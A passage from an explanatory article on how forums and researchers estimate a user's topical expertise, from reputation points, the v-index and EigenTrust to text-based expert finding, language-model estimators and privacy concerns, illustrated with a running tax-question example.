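Upvotes on answers supplied more than half of the points for 78.5 per cent of these users, and upvotes on questions did so for 13.8 per cent. Most of the others got no more than half from any single source. In September 2018, 89 per cent of one user's 38,202 points came from a single question with 6,808 upvotes. People usually ask about things they don't know, though a good question takes thought. In its summary of the study, the IEEE Computer Society asked whether the person who posted one very popular question had expertise or merely a talent for finding a problem that every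 developer would soon meet.

The 13.8 per cent figure would probably be higher today, because question upvotes are now worth double. A user with 400 points from questions and 600 from elsewhere under the 2017 rules had earned 40 per cent by asking. The same votes would now give 800 points out of 1,400, or 57 per cent. Leaving the daily limit aside, anyone who had earned more than a third of their points from questions in 2017 would now have earned most of them that way. The figure also depends on which users the researchers include. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 50,000 users with between 100 and 1,000 points, 22 per cent had earned most of their points by asking.

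A user's points also tend to be concentrated in a few successful answers. The median user had posted 60 answers, and at the median the best-earning answer supplied 12 per cent of the user's points and the top five supplied 29 per cent. If all 60 answers had earned equally, each would have supplied less than 2 per cent. The paper's abstract describes this as "12% of users' entire reputation comes from one single answer", which is easy to misread as saying that 12 per cent of users earned all their points from one answer.

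Of the median user's answers, 35 per cent earned no points and 62 per cent earned at most ten, the value of one upvote. Some of those answers may have been wrong, while others may have been right about a problem that nobody else had.

The share of points that came from answer upvotes rose as users' totals rose from 1,000 to about 40,000, then stayed roughly level. Wang and colleagues conclude that points indicate expertise more reliably among users with high scores than among those with lower ones. Their most extreme example is Jon Skeet, the first user to pass a million points, who had written 34,077 answers and received 374,173 upvotes on them. At ten points each, those upvotes would have earned him about 3.7 million points, so most of them presumably added nothing because of the daily limit.

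This finding covers how people earned their points, but not whether their answers were right or what they were about. If Ana's forum used Stack Overflow's rules, her 40,000 points would be good evidence that she had answered many questions, but no evidence that any of them were about tax.

### The v-index

Wang and colleagues propose a different measure, the v-index. A user has a v-index of v if they have posted v answers that each received at least v upvotes. It is modeled on the h-index, where a researcher has an h-index of h if h of their papers have each received at least h citations.

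Gita's v-index is 1, because none of her answers has two upvotes. Hugo's is 15. The v-index also limits how much a single lucky answer can count. One user in the study had 1,156 points, 72 per cent of them from one answer with 84 upvotes. Only four of that user's nine answers had more than one upvote, so the user's v-index can't be higher than 4.

To test the idea, the researchers checked whether the v-index behaves like the h-index. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in rank order, the h-index correlated at 0.93 with a researcher's citations and 0.52 with their number of papers. The v-index correlated at 0.80 with a user's upvotes and 0.63 with their number of answers. The two patterns are similar, but the comparison can't show that people with a high v-index know more, because the data on users are all counts of posts or votes.

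The v-index corrects for Gita's volume but not for the size of the audience. Twenty answers to very common questions could collect 15 votes each. It also penalises newcomers. Ben has posted twelve times, so his v-index can't exceed 12 however good his answers are. And it covers all of a user's answers together, so the votes Ana earned on camera questions would still count towards her v-index in the tax thread. Mean expertise contribution, another alternative to points, compares each answer with the others on the same question.

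### Scores that spread through a network

Stack Overflow gives every upvote on an answer the same value, whoever casts it. Other systems give more weight to approval from users who have a high score.

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed such a score for peer-to-peer networks, in which members download files directly from one another's computers. Some members of these networks pass off fake or infected files as genuine. The input to EigenTrust is each member's experience of downloading from the others. For every pair, member i counts the satisfactory downloads from member j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, which gives a balance s(i, j). The algorithm then converts the balances into shares:

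c(i, j) = max(s(i, j), 0) / Σₖ max(s(i, k), 0)

Each member therefore has one unit of trust to divide among the others, and can't boost an accomplice by reporting an enormous balance. A member's global trust, t, is the sum of the shares they receive, each multiplied by the global trust of the member who gave it:

t(j) = Σᵢ c(i, j) t(i)

Every value of t depends on the others, so the algorithm starts by giving everyone the same value and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. The final list of values is an eigenvector of the table of shares, which explains the name.

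Suppose three forum members score each other this way. Ana has had three good exchanges with Ben and one with Cleo, who recommended an honest camera repair shop, so Ana gives Ben 0.75 and Cleo 0.25. Ben has dealt only with Ana and gives her 1. Cleo gives Ana and Ben 0.5 each. Each member starts with a score of one third and passes it on in these proportions. After the first round, Ana has 0.50, Ben 0.42 and Cleo 0.08, and the scores eventually settle at 0.47, 0.41 and 0.12. Cleo's final score is a quarter of Ana's and comes entirely from the repair shop recommendation.

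The output is one number for each member, with no record of the subject. That is reasonable for file sharing, where the main worry is fakes, because a member who passes off fake music will probably do the same with films. It works less well on a forum. Members trust Ana for her advice on lenses, and Ana trusts Cleo because of a repair shop, so Cleo gains standing in a thread about tax. The method assumes that people can trust whoever is trusted by those they trust, which is a safer assumption about honesty than about knowledge. It also loses useful information about honesty by counting a negative balance as zero, so a member whom Cleo has cheated gives her the same share as a member who has never met her.

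PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages, works in much the same way, with links in place of downloads. X has published code for its recommendation system that includes "tweepcred", described as a PageRank algorithm for calculating user reputation. It uses connections between users to give each one a reputation value. Other components sort users into communities and identify the topics of posts, so X handles subjects separately from reputation. It is unclear how much tweepcred still matters. The trade news site PPC Land's account of X's algorithm focuses on how quickly a post attracts clicks and replies and on a penalty for accounts that post too often.

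### Scores built from good and bad outcomes

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, had online trade in mind, where a seller either keeps to a contract or does not. Their inputs are the number of good outcomes, g, and the number of bad ones, d. The output is a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value from 0 to 1 is as the probability that the next outcome will be good. Its mean serves as the score:

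score = (g + 1) / (g + d + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 give everyone one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one. Dev, with no history, scores 0.5. Someone with three good outcomes out of three scores 0.8, and someone with 300 out of 300 scores 0.997. Statisticians call this pull towards a starting value "shrinkage", and it weakens as real outcomes accumulate.

Volume alone does not raise this score much. Ana, with 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, scores 0.90, and Ben, with 11 good answers and one bad one, scores 0.86. But the score still favours people who choose easy questions. Gita, who got all 1,000 of her easy questions right, scores 0.999, while Hugo, who got 18 of 20 hard questions right, scores 0.86.

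The formula doesn't include an answer's subject either, though a site could account for it by keeping separate counts by subject. Suppose Ana has answered two tax questions, both wrongly. Her score over all subjects is still 0.90, because two errors barely affect a score based on a thousand answers. Her score on tax alone, with no good outcomes and two bad ones, is 0.25.

Deciding what counts as a good outcome is harder. A buyer knows whether the parcel came, but someone who follows Ana's tax advice may never learn that it was wrong, because the tax office checks few returns. A forum that adopted the formula would probably have to count upvotes as good outcomes and downvotes as bad ones, so the score would measure approval, as Stack Overflow's does.

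### Two sets of rules now in use

Apache Answer is open-source software for running a question-and-answer site, so Ana's forum could install it. The points table in Apache Answer's *Reputation* closely follows Stack Overflow's, and the points again don't depend on a post's subject. A user gains ten points for an upvote on a question or an answer, 15 for an accepted answer and two for accepting one, and loses a few for downvotes, with a limit of 200 points a day.

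On X's Community Notes, contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate those notes as helpful or not. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) describes two scores for each contributor, both computed with openly published code. The writing impact score rises when others consistently rate a contributor's notes as helpful. The rating impact score rises when a contributor's rating matches the note's final status and falls when it does not.

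This score resembles the beta score in comparing a person's judgements with later outcomes, but here the contributors themselves decide the outcome. X shows a note as helpful only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it well. This makes it harder for one faction to control the outcome, but it doesn't check the note against the facts. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out that the system may push contributors to vote as they expect the majority to vote, because those who repeatedly disagree can lose the right to write notes.

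The scores don't distinguish between subjects. A contributor needs a rating impact of 5 to start writing notes and may then write one on any post, so someone who earned the points by rating notes about football can write about vaccines. Mohammadi and colleagues note that complex posts often require specialist knowledge that many contributors lack.

### What the scores are for

Site-wide points are better suited to running a community than to measuring knowledge. Stack Overflow co-founder Joel Spolsky explained in *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018), on his blog Joel on Software, that an upvote moves useful answers to the top of the page and tells the writer that the effort helped someone, which "can be incredibly motivating".

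To test whether upvotes motivate people to contribute, Jiang sampled 12,182 Stack Overflow users between August 2023 and January 2024 who had recently posted an answer with no net downvotes, and gave one anonymous upvote to a random half of them. Within 21 days, 30.5 per cent of the users who got the upvote had written another answer, compared with 26.1 per cent of the rest. The quality of the later answers stayed about the same. Using a model of why people contribute, Jiang estimated that contributions would fall to 26 per cent of their usual level if users did not care about recognition, but only to 84 per cent if they did not care about the privileges that points unlock. Each upvote both added ten points and showed that an answer had helped a stranger, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect depended on the running total of points.

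Points also discourage abuse. A spammer loses 100 points at a time, and anyone who votes down an answer loses points too. Upvoting ordinarily requires 15 points and downvoting 125, although new users now get some "free votes" before that (Stack Overflow, 2025). Dev could not open ten accounts this morning and use them to bury Ben's answer. The protection is incomplete, though. Jiang spent months answering programming questions to earn voting rights for several accounts, then used them to hand out 6,024 upvotes, worth about 60,000 points, that had little to do with how much the recipients knew. Thresholds also keep out honest newcomers. In a post about possible changes to the reputation system, Stack Overflow staff conceded that the site has a high barrier to entry.

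Scores are also quick to read. Checking Ana's total takes a second, while reading her old answers would take an evening. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) describes the purpose of scores as letting people judge a service or a stranger before depending on them. Ana's total is some evidence that she is honest. A member who has kept a good name for years probably isn't a spammer and has something to lose by lying, but dishonesty wasn't the problem with Ana's tax answer.

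A site can record the subject and keep most of these benefits. Atlassian's *Votes and experts*, a help page for the software company's question-and-answer tool, describes a points system with an overall leader board and one for each topic. It also describes profiles that list each user's areas of expertise. On such a forum, Ana would be near the top of the camera board and absent from the tax board.

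## Inferring topical knowledge from what the author has written

Unlike Ana's points, each of her posts is about a particular subject. Any earlier posts that she or Ben wrote about tax are still on the site. Ana has written about a thousand posts, too many for the asker to read. A program can sort them by subject in seconds, but it is harder to work out from the text what she knows.

### From old posts to an estimate

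The program first collects everything the author posted before the answer in question. It leaves out the answer itself so that the asker weighs its content only once. Cleo's answer quotes the relevant rules, so including it would raise the estimate of her tax knowledge, which would then make the same answer look more credible.

Next, the program assigns each post to a subject. Tags are the simplest way to do this, but people leave them off or choose vague ones. Le, Croft and colleagues (2020), in *A Large-scale Study of Security Vulnerability Support on Developer Q&A Websites*, collected 71,329 posts about security flaws from Stack Overflow and its sister site Security Stack Exchange. More than a fifth of them, 15,440, had no tag marking them as security posts, and the researchers found them by searching the text for keywords. Topic models sort posts by the words that tend to occur together.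 Embeddings are lists of numbers that a program learns for words or texts, with similar numbers for similar meanings, so they help when the asker writes "write off" and an accountant writes "depreciate". *Remedies against the Vocabulary Gap in Information Retrieval* (2017) describes a small network that learns embeddings for experts as well as words by predicting an expert from a query word, so that the two can be compared directly.

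The program then scores how close each post is to the present question, from 0 to 1, and gives older posts less weight. *Mining Expertise and Interests from Social Media* (Guy, Avraham and colleagues, 2013) multiplies a document's score by e^(−αT), where T is the number of days since its last update and α sets how fast the score fades. *Mining Half a Billion Topical Experts Across Multiple Social Networks* (Spasojevic, Bhattacharyya and Rao, 2016) reports that Klout, a company that scored social media users, looked only at the latest 90 days of messages. Scores should fade faster for subjects that change often, such as tax rules, than for subjects like depth of field, where a good explanation from 2010 is still good.

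The last step combines the posts into an estimate. One simple way is

estimate = (4 × 0.6 + Σ wᵢgᵢ) / (4 + Σ wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the closeness of post i multiplied by its weight for age, and the grade gᵢ is the probability, judging only by its text, that post i was right. The 0.6 is the tax knowledge the asker assumes in any newcomer, and the 4 makes that assumption count as much as four fully relevant posts. The beta reputation score uses the same shrinkage. If the estimate is the mean of a beta distribution, the distribution's standard deviation is √[estimate × (1 − estimate) / (5 + Σ wᵢ)].

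Suppose Ana has written 1,000 answers, two of them about tax. Both are two years old, and a post loses half its weight every two years. In each she justifies her answer by what she has always done, so the program grades them 0.3. Ben has written twelve posts, all recent: five about what photographers can deduct, three about invoices and four about cameras. His deduction and invoice posts name a rule and its limits, so the program grades them 0.9. It gives the deduction posts a closeness of 0.9 and the invoice posts 0.5.

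| Author | Posts that count | Total weight | Grade | Estimated tax knowledge | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 8 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | none | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Ben ranks above Ana even though he has only twelve posts. His estimate stays below 0.9 because it is based on only eight posts. The asker knows little more about Ana's knowledge of tax than about Dev's.

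The calculation ignores Ana's 998 posts about photography, which takes an explicit rule. Two posts on the same forum almost always have something in common, so a program will rarely score their closeness as exactly zero. If Ana's photography posts had an average closeness of only 0.02 and an average age weight of 0.5, they would add a total weight of about 10. With a grade of 0.9, which is fair for posts about lenses, they would raise her estimate for tax to 0.78, level with Ben's. A cut-off below which a post counts for nothing prevents this. Whether a good record on lenses should count for anything on tax should be decided separately, rather than left to the combined effect of small closeness scores.

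The grades matter most and are the hardest to get. Other users' reactions can supply them, but some methods use only the author's text.

### Two formulas for finding an expert

A new employee often doesn't know which colleague to ask, so companies faced a version of this problem before forums did. In *A language modeling framework for expert finding*, Balog, Azzopardi and de Rijke (2008) use Bayes' rule to show that the probability that a candidate ca is an expert on a query q is proportional to p(q | ca) × p(ca). The factor p(ca) is what one believes about the candidate before searching. It could reflect seniority or a reputation score, but Balog and colleagues give every candidate the same value. The factor p(q | ca) is the probability that the candidate would write the words of the query, and they estimate it in two ways.

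The candidate model pools everything linked to a person into one body of text and compares the query with that:

p(q | ca) = Πₜ [(1 − λ) Σ_d p(t | d) p(d | ca) + λ p(t)]^n(t,q)

The product runs over the words t of the query q, and n(t, q) is the number of times t occurs in q. The sum runs over the candidate's documents d. The term p(t | d) is the share of the words in d that are t, p(d | ca) is how strongly d represents the candidate ca, and p(t) is the share of t in the whole collection.

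The document model compares the query with each document separately and then adds up the results:

p(q | ca) = Σ_d { Πₜ [(1 − λ) p(t | d) + λ p(t)]^n(t,q) } p(d | ca)

In both, λ = β / (β + n), where n is the number of words in the candidate's documents or in the single document, and β is the average of that number. This is shrinkage again, since the formula relies more on the collection as a whole when there is less text. *Quality-aware skill translation models for expert finding on StackOverflow* (2019) points out that without the λ term, one missing query word would make the whole product zero.

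The two models score an author differently when the words of a query are spread across the author's posts. Someone who writes about cameras in some posts and about deducting a home office in others can match "deduct camera" well under the candidate model. The document model gives a high score only when both words occur in the same post.

Suppose every post on the forum is 100 words long, so λ is 0.5 in the document model. "Deduct" makes up 4 per cent of the words in a post on deducting equipment and 0.02 per cent of all words on the forum. "Camera" makes up 4 per cent of the words in a post on photography, 2 per cent in the post on deductions and 2 per cent of all words on the forum. The table gives each post's smoothed word probabilities and their product.

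| Kind of post | "deduct" | "camera" | Score of one post | Ana has | Ben has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On deducting equipment | 0.0201 | 0.02 | 0.000402 | 2 | 5 |
| On photography | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.000003 | 998 | 4 |
| On invoices | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0 | 3 |

Adding up the scores of each author's posts gives Ana 0.0038 and Ben 0.0020, so the document model ranks Ana higher. Nearly four fifths of her total comes from her 998 photography posts, each of which scores almost nothing. The result depends on the weights p(d | ca). The simplest setting that Balog and colleagues use gives the same weight to every document that mentions a candidate, whether the candidate has twelve documents or a thousand. If each author's weights instead add up to one, Ben's score is 44 times Ana's.

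As a compromise, Guy and colleagues multiply each person's score by ln(N / Nₚ), where N is the number of documents in the system and Nₚ is the number linked to that person. On a forum with 100,000 posts, this factor is 9.0 for Ben and 4.6 for Ana, so Ben scores slightly higher, with 0.0183 to Ana's 0.0175.

Balog and colleagues tested both models on 331,037 pages from the World Wide Web Consortium's website, using queries from the Text REtrieval Conference, where research groups test their search systems on the same documents and queries. One measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the top name is always a real expert and 0.5 if the first real expert is always second. The document model scored higher than the candidate model in both years, with 0.61 against 0.47 on the 2005 queries and 0.94 against 0.73 on the 2006 queries.

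A score of 0.94 is impressive, but it depends on who counted as an expert. In 2005, the queries were the names of the consortium's working groups, and the right answers were the members of each group. In 2006, people assessed the candidates by hand. These tests show that text can be used to identify the people who work on a subject, but they don't measure whether those people are right about it.

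### Topics instead of words

Le and colleagues measured knowledge by topic using latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). This method finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each text as a mixture of those groups, such as 70 per cent one topic and 30 per cent another. Their statistical measure was nearly the same for any number of topics from 11 to 17, so three of the researchers read the results and chose 13 topics, including malware and brute-force attacks. With 12 topics the model merged two kinds of web attack, and with 14 it began to split topics by platform. A topic model for Ana's forum would involve a similar choice, since tax might end up in a broad topic along with insurance and pricing.

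Their measure of specific expertise for topic i is

Σₚ LDA(Q(p), Tᵢ) ⊙ LDA(K(u))

For each question p with an accepted answer, the first term is the share of topic Tᵢ in the question. The second term is the share of each of the 13 topics in K(u), the text of all the security answers by u, the user who wrote the accepted answer. ⊙ means multiplying topic by topic. The result shows what the people who answer questions on a topic usually write about.

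Suppose the asker's question is 70 per cent tax and 30 per cent cameras. Two thirds of Ben's posts are about tax, so his product for tax is 0.7 × 0.67 = 0.47. Ana's is 0.7 × 0.002, or about 0.001. The site needs to keep the products for each topic separate, because adding them up would give Ana 0.30 and Ben 0.57, making her look about half as suitable as Ben because of her posts about lenses.

Le and colleagues also measured general expertise, using the reputation scores of the people who gave accepted answers, and the two measures gave different results. On Stack Overflow, the people who answered malware questions had the lowest average reputation of all 13 topics. Malware was also one of three topics whose answerers usually kept to that topic. A reader who chose by reputation would have passed over these specialists, much as the asker might pass over Ben.

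The measure has two drawbacks for judging a single post. K(u) includes the accepted answer itself, so someone who has written only one security answer will match the question closely. The measure also uses shares, which don't reflect how much a person has written or whether any of it was correct.

### Interest and knowledge

Balog and colleagues assume that the more likely someone is to write about a subject, the more likely they are to be an expert on it. The main weakness of inferring knowledge from text is that people also write a lot about things they are trying to learn and things that annoy them.

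Guy and colleagues asked 670 employees at their own company, IBM, to rate their expertise and their interest, from 1 to 5, in each of 25 topics that the company's internal social media linked them to. Across the 16,750 answers, interest averaged 3.43 and expertise 3.04. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.7, so posting history is evidence of knowledge. But in 39.3 per cent of cases people rated their interest higher than their expertise.

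In 11.7 per cent of cases expertise was higher, mostly for projects that had ended and for tools that employees had to use. People rarely post voluntarily about work of that kind. An accountant who deals with tax all day may prefer to talk about lenses in the evening. If Ben had posted only about lenses, the formula above would leave him at 0.60, like Dev, which is right because having no posts about tax isn't evidence of ignorance.

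Forums were the least precise of the eight sources that Guy and colleagues compared. For each source, they listed the 100 people with the strongest links to a topic and averaged those people's ratings of their own expertise. People who had replied in forum threads averaged 2.90, below the whole survey's average of 3.04. The researchers suggest that employees use forums for one-off problems outside their main areas. People whom colleagues had tagged with the topic averaged 4.25, but those tags are other people's judgements.

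Klout measured an author's interest in a topic by comparing their activity on it with their activity on other topics, and measured their expertise by comparing them with everyone else. Eight of Ben's twelve posts are about tax or invoices, which suggests a strong interest. If hardly anyone else on the forum has written eight posts on those subjects, he would also count as an expert. Both measures use the same posts, and neither depends on whether the posts were right.

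To test its scores, Klout had 38 evaluators rank people they knew by expertise on various topics. The frequency of a topic in people's tweets put 67 per cent of pairs in the same order as the evaluators did. For Facebook messages the figure was 54 per cent, barely better than chance. The evaluators agreed with one another about 84 per cent of the time, so tweets carry some information about expertise, but much less than an acquaintance has. On machine learning, a measure based on shared links gave the top score to KDnuggets, a news site, and no score to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field.

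### What else the wording shows

How people write about a subject may reveal more about their knowledge of it than how often they write about it. *RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2025) gives the example of camera shopping, where novices describe what they want to do, while experts specify technical constraints and components. Earlier research on web search found the same pattern, with experts using more exact vocabulary and novices asking more clarifying questions. A program could probably recognise Ana as an expert on cameras from the way she discusses buying one.

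Technical vocabulary can be misleading, though. Park, Tark and Gong (2026) point out in *ExPerT* that novices may adopt terms they don't fully understand and that experts may simplify a question to save time. In their study, experts typed specialist terms faster and more evenly than beginners did, but forum readers can't see how a post was typed.

Conditions are harder to pick up secondhand. In his answer to the asker, as in his earlier posts about deductions, Ben says that the amount depends on how much of the work is paid. Someone who has only heard that cameras are deductible can't say when they are not. Readers can also check a stated condition against the rules. Cleo could list conditions too, so listing them is evidence of knowledge but not of honesty. This inference is based on reasoning about how knowledge works, not on measured accuracy.

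If Ana returns to an old thread to say that she got a rule wrong, she has shown that she didn't know it then and does now. The program should lower its grade for the old post and raise its estimate of what she knows now. Her correction also shows that she cares about being right. Counting only the error would discourage authors from correcting themselves, and an author with no corrections may just not have noticed any mistakes.

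The level of a question is better evidence of what its author knows than the fact that they asked one. If Ana asked last year what depreciation means, she probably isn't an authority on it now. But experts ask questions too, often ones that nobody can answer. At IBM, people who started forum threads, many of which were questions, averaged 3.16 for expertise, higher than the people who replied.

### Language models as estimators

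A language model can look for all these signs at once, without anyone defining them in advance. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) describes several ways to prompt one. The simplest asks directly for the writer's level. Another asks several times and takes the majority answer. A third has the model pick out aspects of the text, such as terminology and reasoning style, judge the writer on each, and combine the judgements.

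Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, applied seven models to 27,188 messages that 43 people wrote on one company's Slack between 2017 and 2024. Without worked examples, the models estimated each person's knowledge of various domains from each channel separately, and the program averaged the estimates. The researchers then asked 27 of the people to rate themselves on the domains the system had found. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, differed from these self-ratings by an average of 21 points out of 100, and the GPT models did considerably worse.

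An error of 21 points may be little better than a constant guess. If people's ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a program that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average, and if the ratings clustered around some value, a constant guess could be closer. The participants also rated only the domains that the system had extracted, so the error doesn't include anything they knew that the system missed. The researchers chose from the models available in October 2025, and newer ones may do better.

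Accuracy depended only weakly on how much a person had written, although the totals ranged from 3 messages to 10,819. This suggests that the standard deviations in the table above, which shrink as posts accumulate, may be too small. They would be right if each post were independent evidence. But a program that mistakes confident prose for knowledge will make the same mistake on a thousand confident posts, and its estimate will look precise while staying wrong. A sensible system would keep the uncertainty above some minimum, however many posts it has.

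Park and colleagues obtained much smaller errors. Forty students typed 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business into a chatbot, and rated their own expertise on each question from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). GPT-4.1's estimates of these ratings were off by an average of 0.488 points from the text alone and 0.398 when it also had data on how the student typed. The best of the four earlier methods in the comparison was off by 1.162.

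The students rated themselves novices on 651 of the 1,270 questions, so a program that always answered "novice" would be off by 0.95 on average, less than any of the four earlier methods. The text-only error is about half that, which is a real improvement. However, the model had ten examples of each student's own questions and ratings. Some of its success may come from learning how highly each student tends to rate themselves, and a forum has no such examples for Ana.

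Both studies treat people's self-assessments as the truth. That is a serious problem with Ana, who is confident about tax and writes that way. She might well rate her knowledge of camera tax at 70 out of 100. A model that read her posts and also answered 70 would have no error on this test, but its estimate would be wrong for the same reason as hers. Kostric and colleagues designed their study to avoid this. Participants described their needs to a shopping assistant to find a hidden target product. They rated their own knowledge and took a technical quiz, and the researchers compared which better predicted success at the task. The equivalent for a forum would be to test the estimates against earlier answers that someone had checked.

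### Posts that a machine wrote

All these methods assume that the author wrote the text. In *Finding Experts in Social Media Data using a Hybrid Approach*, a report on a prototype search tool, Brady (2021) notes that text alone is a poor guide to credibility because someone may have falsified the documents. Falsifying them now takes less effort. Watanabe and Ishimaru mention tools that rephrase a person's messages in real time to suit the audience, and anyone can ask a chatbot to write a whole post.

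Chatbots weaken fluent prose as evidence of knowledge, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 80 per cent of posts about tax by people who know the subject are fluent and exact, and 20 per cent of posts by people who don't. A reader who is initially 50 per cent confident that an author knows tax should become 80 per cent confident after reading a fluent post. Now suppose that half of each group have a chatbot write their posts, and that those posts are always fluent. The shares become 90 and 60 per cent, and the reader's confidence should rise only to 60 per cent. Reading more of the author's posts hardly helps, because an author who used a chatbot once has probably used it for the others.

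If Dev pasted the one-line reply from a good model, it could be more reliable than anything Ana writes about tax. But a history of pasted answers is mostly evidence about the model, and is weak evidence of whether the author would notice that the model had assumed the wrong country.

Posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are safer evidence that the author knew the subject, but weighting posts by age discounts them the most. If posts lose half their weight every two years, a post from that month now counts for about a quarter. A site could discount posts more slowly on subjects that change little. Beginner's questions should also keep most of their value as evidence, since few people gain anything by pretending to know less than they do.

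Typing data might reveal pasted text, because a pasted answer has no typing rhythm. But collecting it would mean recording every member's keystrokes, which many people would find worse than the pasted answers.

### The objection to profiling

Scoring a person by having a program read everything they have written is uncomfortable, even without keystrokes. Ana wrote her posts to help people with lenses and never agreed to be assessed. Old posts can also reveal a lot when combined. A few questions about tax deductions could disclose a member's income, a divorce or an illness. Klout scored people on a large scale, rating 650 million accounts on more than 9,000 topics every day. It asked registered users for access to their accounts, but it also collected public tweets through a data company. Anyone could look up the topics on which it rated a given Twitter user.

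Inferring Ana's knowledge from her posts is easier to justify because the posts are public and the asker could read them anyway. Guy and colleagues give the public nature of social media as a reason to prefer it to email, which is more sensitive. But reading a few of Ana's posts to decide whether to take her advice is different from keeping a permanent file on her that strangers can search for other purposes. An employer or insurer might look up her score, for example.

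Judging an answer requires much less data than Klout collected. When someone asks a question, the site can estimate an author's knowledge of that subject alone, using only posts on the same site, and then discard the estimate. In the example, Ben's estimate used eight of his posts, none of them about cameras. The site can also show the asker the relevant posts instead of a score, so that the asker can judge them and Ben has no unexplained score to object to. Authors should be able to see and dispute the program's estimates of their knowledge. Watanabe and Ishimaru, who call for privacy-preserving versions of such systems, let participants log in to see their own estimates and add their own ratings.

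Authors should also be able to opt out, but this would disadvantage everyone else. The program would treat an author who opts out like a newcomer, with an estimate of 0.60. Ben's estimate would drop from 0.78 and Ana's would rise from 0.54, so authors with poor records have the most to gain from opting out. If many of them did, 0.60 would be too high for the group as a whole, and a site that lowered it would penalise members who only wanted privacy. A partial remedy is to let authors withdraw all their posts on a subject from the calculation but not choose among them, so that nobody can keep only the posts that raise their estimate.

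## Inferring topical knowledge from other users' reactions

A program can identify the topics of Ben's old posts from their text, but it can only guess whether the posts were right. Other members' reactions give further evidence. Askers accepted some of his answers, readers voted on them, and other authors either wrote competing answers or left the question to him. A site-wide points total adds up these reactions across all subjects, but the site could also count them for tax alone.

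### Counting good answers

Suppose the forum counts an answer as good if the asker accepted it or it has more upvotes than downvotes. Ana's two tax answers were wrong, but both count as good because other photographers who deduct everything voted for them. Suppose also that Ben has written ten tax answers, rather than the earlier eight, and that nine of them count as good. Ana's raw rate is then 100 per cent and Ben's is 90.

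Two answers are not much to go on. An author whose tax answers are good 60 per cent of the time would get two out of two in 36 per cent of cases, but nine or more out of ten in only 5 per cent. Shrinkage, as in the beta reputation score, allows for this by starting every author with some imaginary answers. If the prior has a mean of 0.6 and a weight of 10, each author starts with ten imaginary answers, six of them good:

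estimate = (6 + good answers) / (10 + all answers)

Ana's estimate is 8/12, or 0.67, and Ben's is 15/20, or 0.75, so Ben now ranks first.

A site can set the mean of the prior to the share of all its tax answers that readers found good. The weight depends on how much authors differ. A beta distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a weight of 10 has a standard deviation of 0.15, so a site that uses it assumes that most authors' true rates lie between 0.45 and 0.75. If authors differ more than that, the site should choose a smaller weight so that a few answers count for more.

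The exact weight doesn't matter much here, because Ben has the higher estimate with any weight above about 0.9. But the two estimates have standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.09, so there is roughly a 30 per cent chance that Ana's true rate is higher.

*Towards Robust Expert Finding in Community Question Answering Platforms* (2025) describes a different correction for small numbers. The system multiplies the share of a user's answers that askers accepted by the user's activity in the topic relative to the most active user's. If the busiest tax author has written 100 answers and Ben has written 10, Ben's 0.9 becomes 0.9 × 10/100 = 0.09. An author with 40 accepted answers out of 100 scores 0.40. The system uses the result to estimate how likely someone is to answer a new question, which is useful for deciding whom to notify. It is a poor way to decide whom to believe, because it pulls the estimates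 for less active authors towards zero instead of towards the average.

A user's record of approval is useful only if it predicts how readers will receive their next answer. *Using digital traces to analyze software work* (2025) counted how many questions on each programming skill a Stack Overflow user had answered in the previous two calendar years. Users who had answered more questions on the skills that a new question involved tended to get more upvotes for answering it.

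Posnett, Warburg and colleagues, in *Mining Stack Exchange*, found that early differences in users' answer scores persist. They studied users who had written more than ten answers on Server Fault, a sister site of Stack Overflow for people who run computer systems. They ranked these users by the average score of their first five answers, where an answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. The top 5 per cent kept scoring higher than everyone else, and the bottom 5 per cent kept lagging behind. On a scale from 0 (a user's early scores don't predict later ones) to 1 (users always stay on the same side of the average), persistence was 0.49.

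The top group's later scores were somewhat lower than their first five. Shrinkage accounts for this drop, which happens because a group chosen for high early scores will include some people who were lucky. The scores on Ben's ten answers are therefore informative, but there are too few of them to use without adjustment.

Posnett and colleagues also found that people's answers scored virtually the same in the first and second halves of their time on the site. Longer membership, which many forums display next to a post, therefore wasn't evidence of better answers. Scores across the whole site fell over the years, so a program should compare an answer's score with those of other answers from the same period.

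None of this shows that authors with high scores knew more about the topic. Some people write clearly from their first day on, and readers may vote for the clear writing.

### Owls and sparrows

A count of good answers treats an answer that beat thirteen rivals like one that had no competition. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2014), in *Sparrows and Owls*, proposed a measure that takes the competition into account. They call it mean expertise contribution, or MEC:

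MEC(u, t) = (1 / |Q(u, t)|) × Σ AU(u, q) × D(q) / D_avg(t)

Here Q(u, t) is the set of questions on topic t that user u answered, and the sum runs over those questions. AU(u, q) is the usefulness of the user's answer to question q, which the researchers measure as 1 divided by the answer's rank by votes among all answers to that question. D(q) is the number of answers the question received, which they call its debatableness and treat as a sign of difficulty. D_avg(t) is the average number of answers to questions on the topic.

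Suppose an author has answered two questions on a topic where questions get 2.27 answers on average. Their answer ranked first of six on one question and second of three on the other. The first answer contributes 1 × 6/2.27 = 2.64 and the second contributes 1/2 × 3/2.27 = 0.66, so the author's MEC is the average, 1.65. An author who always writes the best answer to questions with an average number of answers has an MEC of 1.

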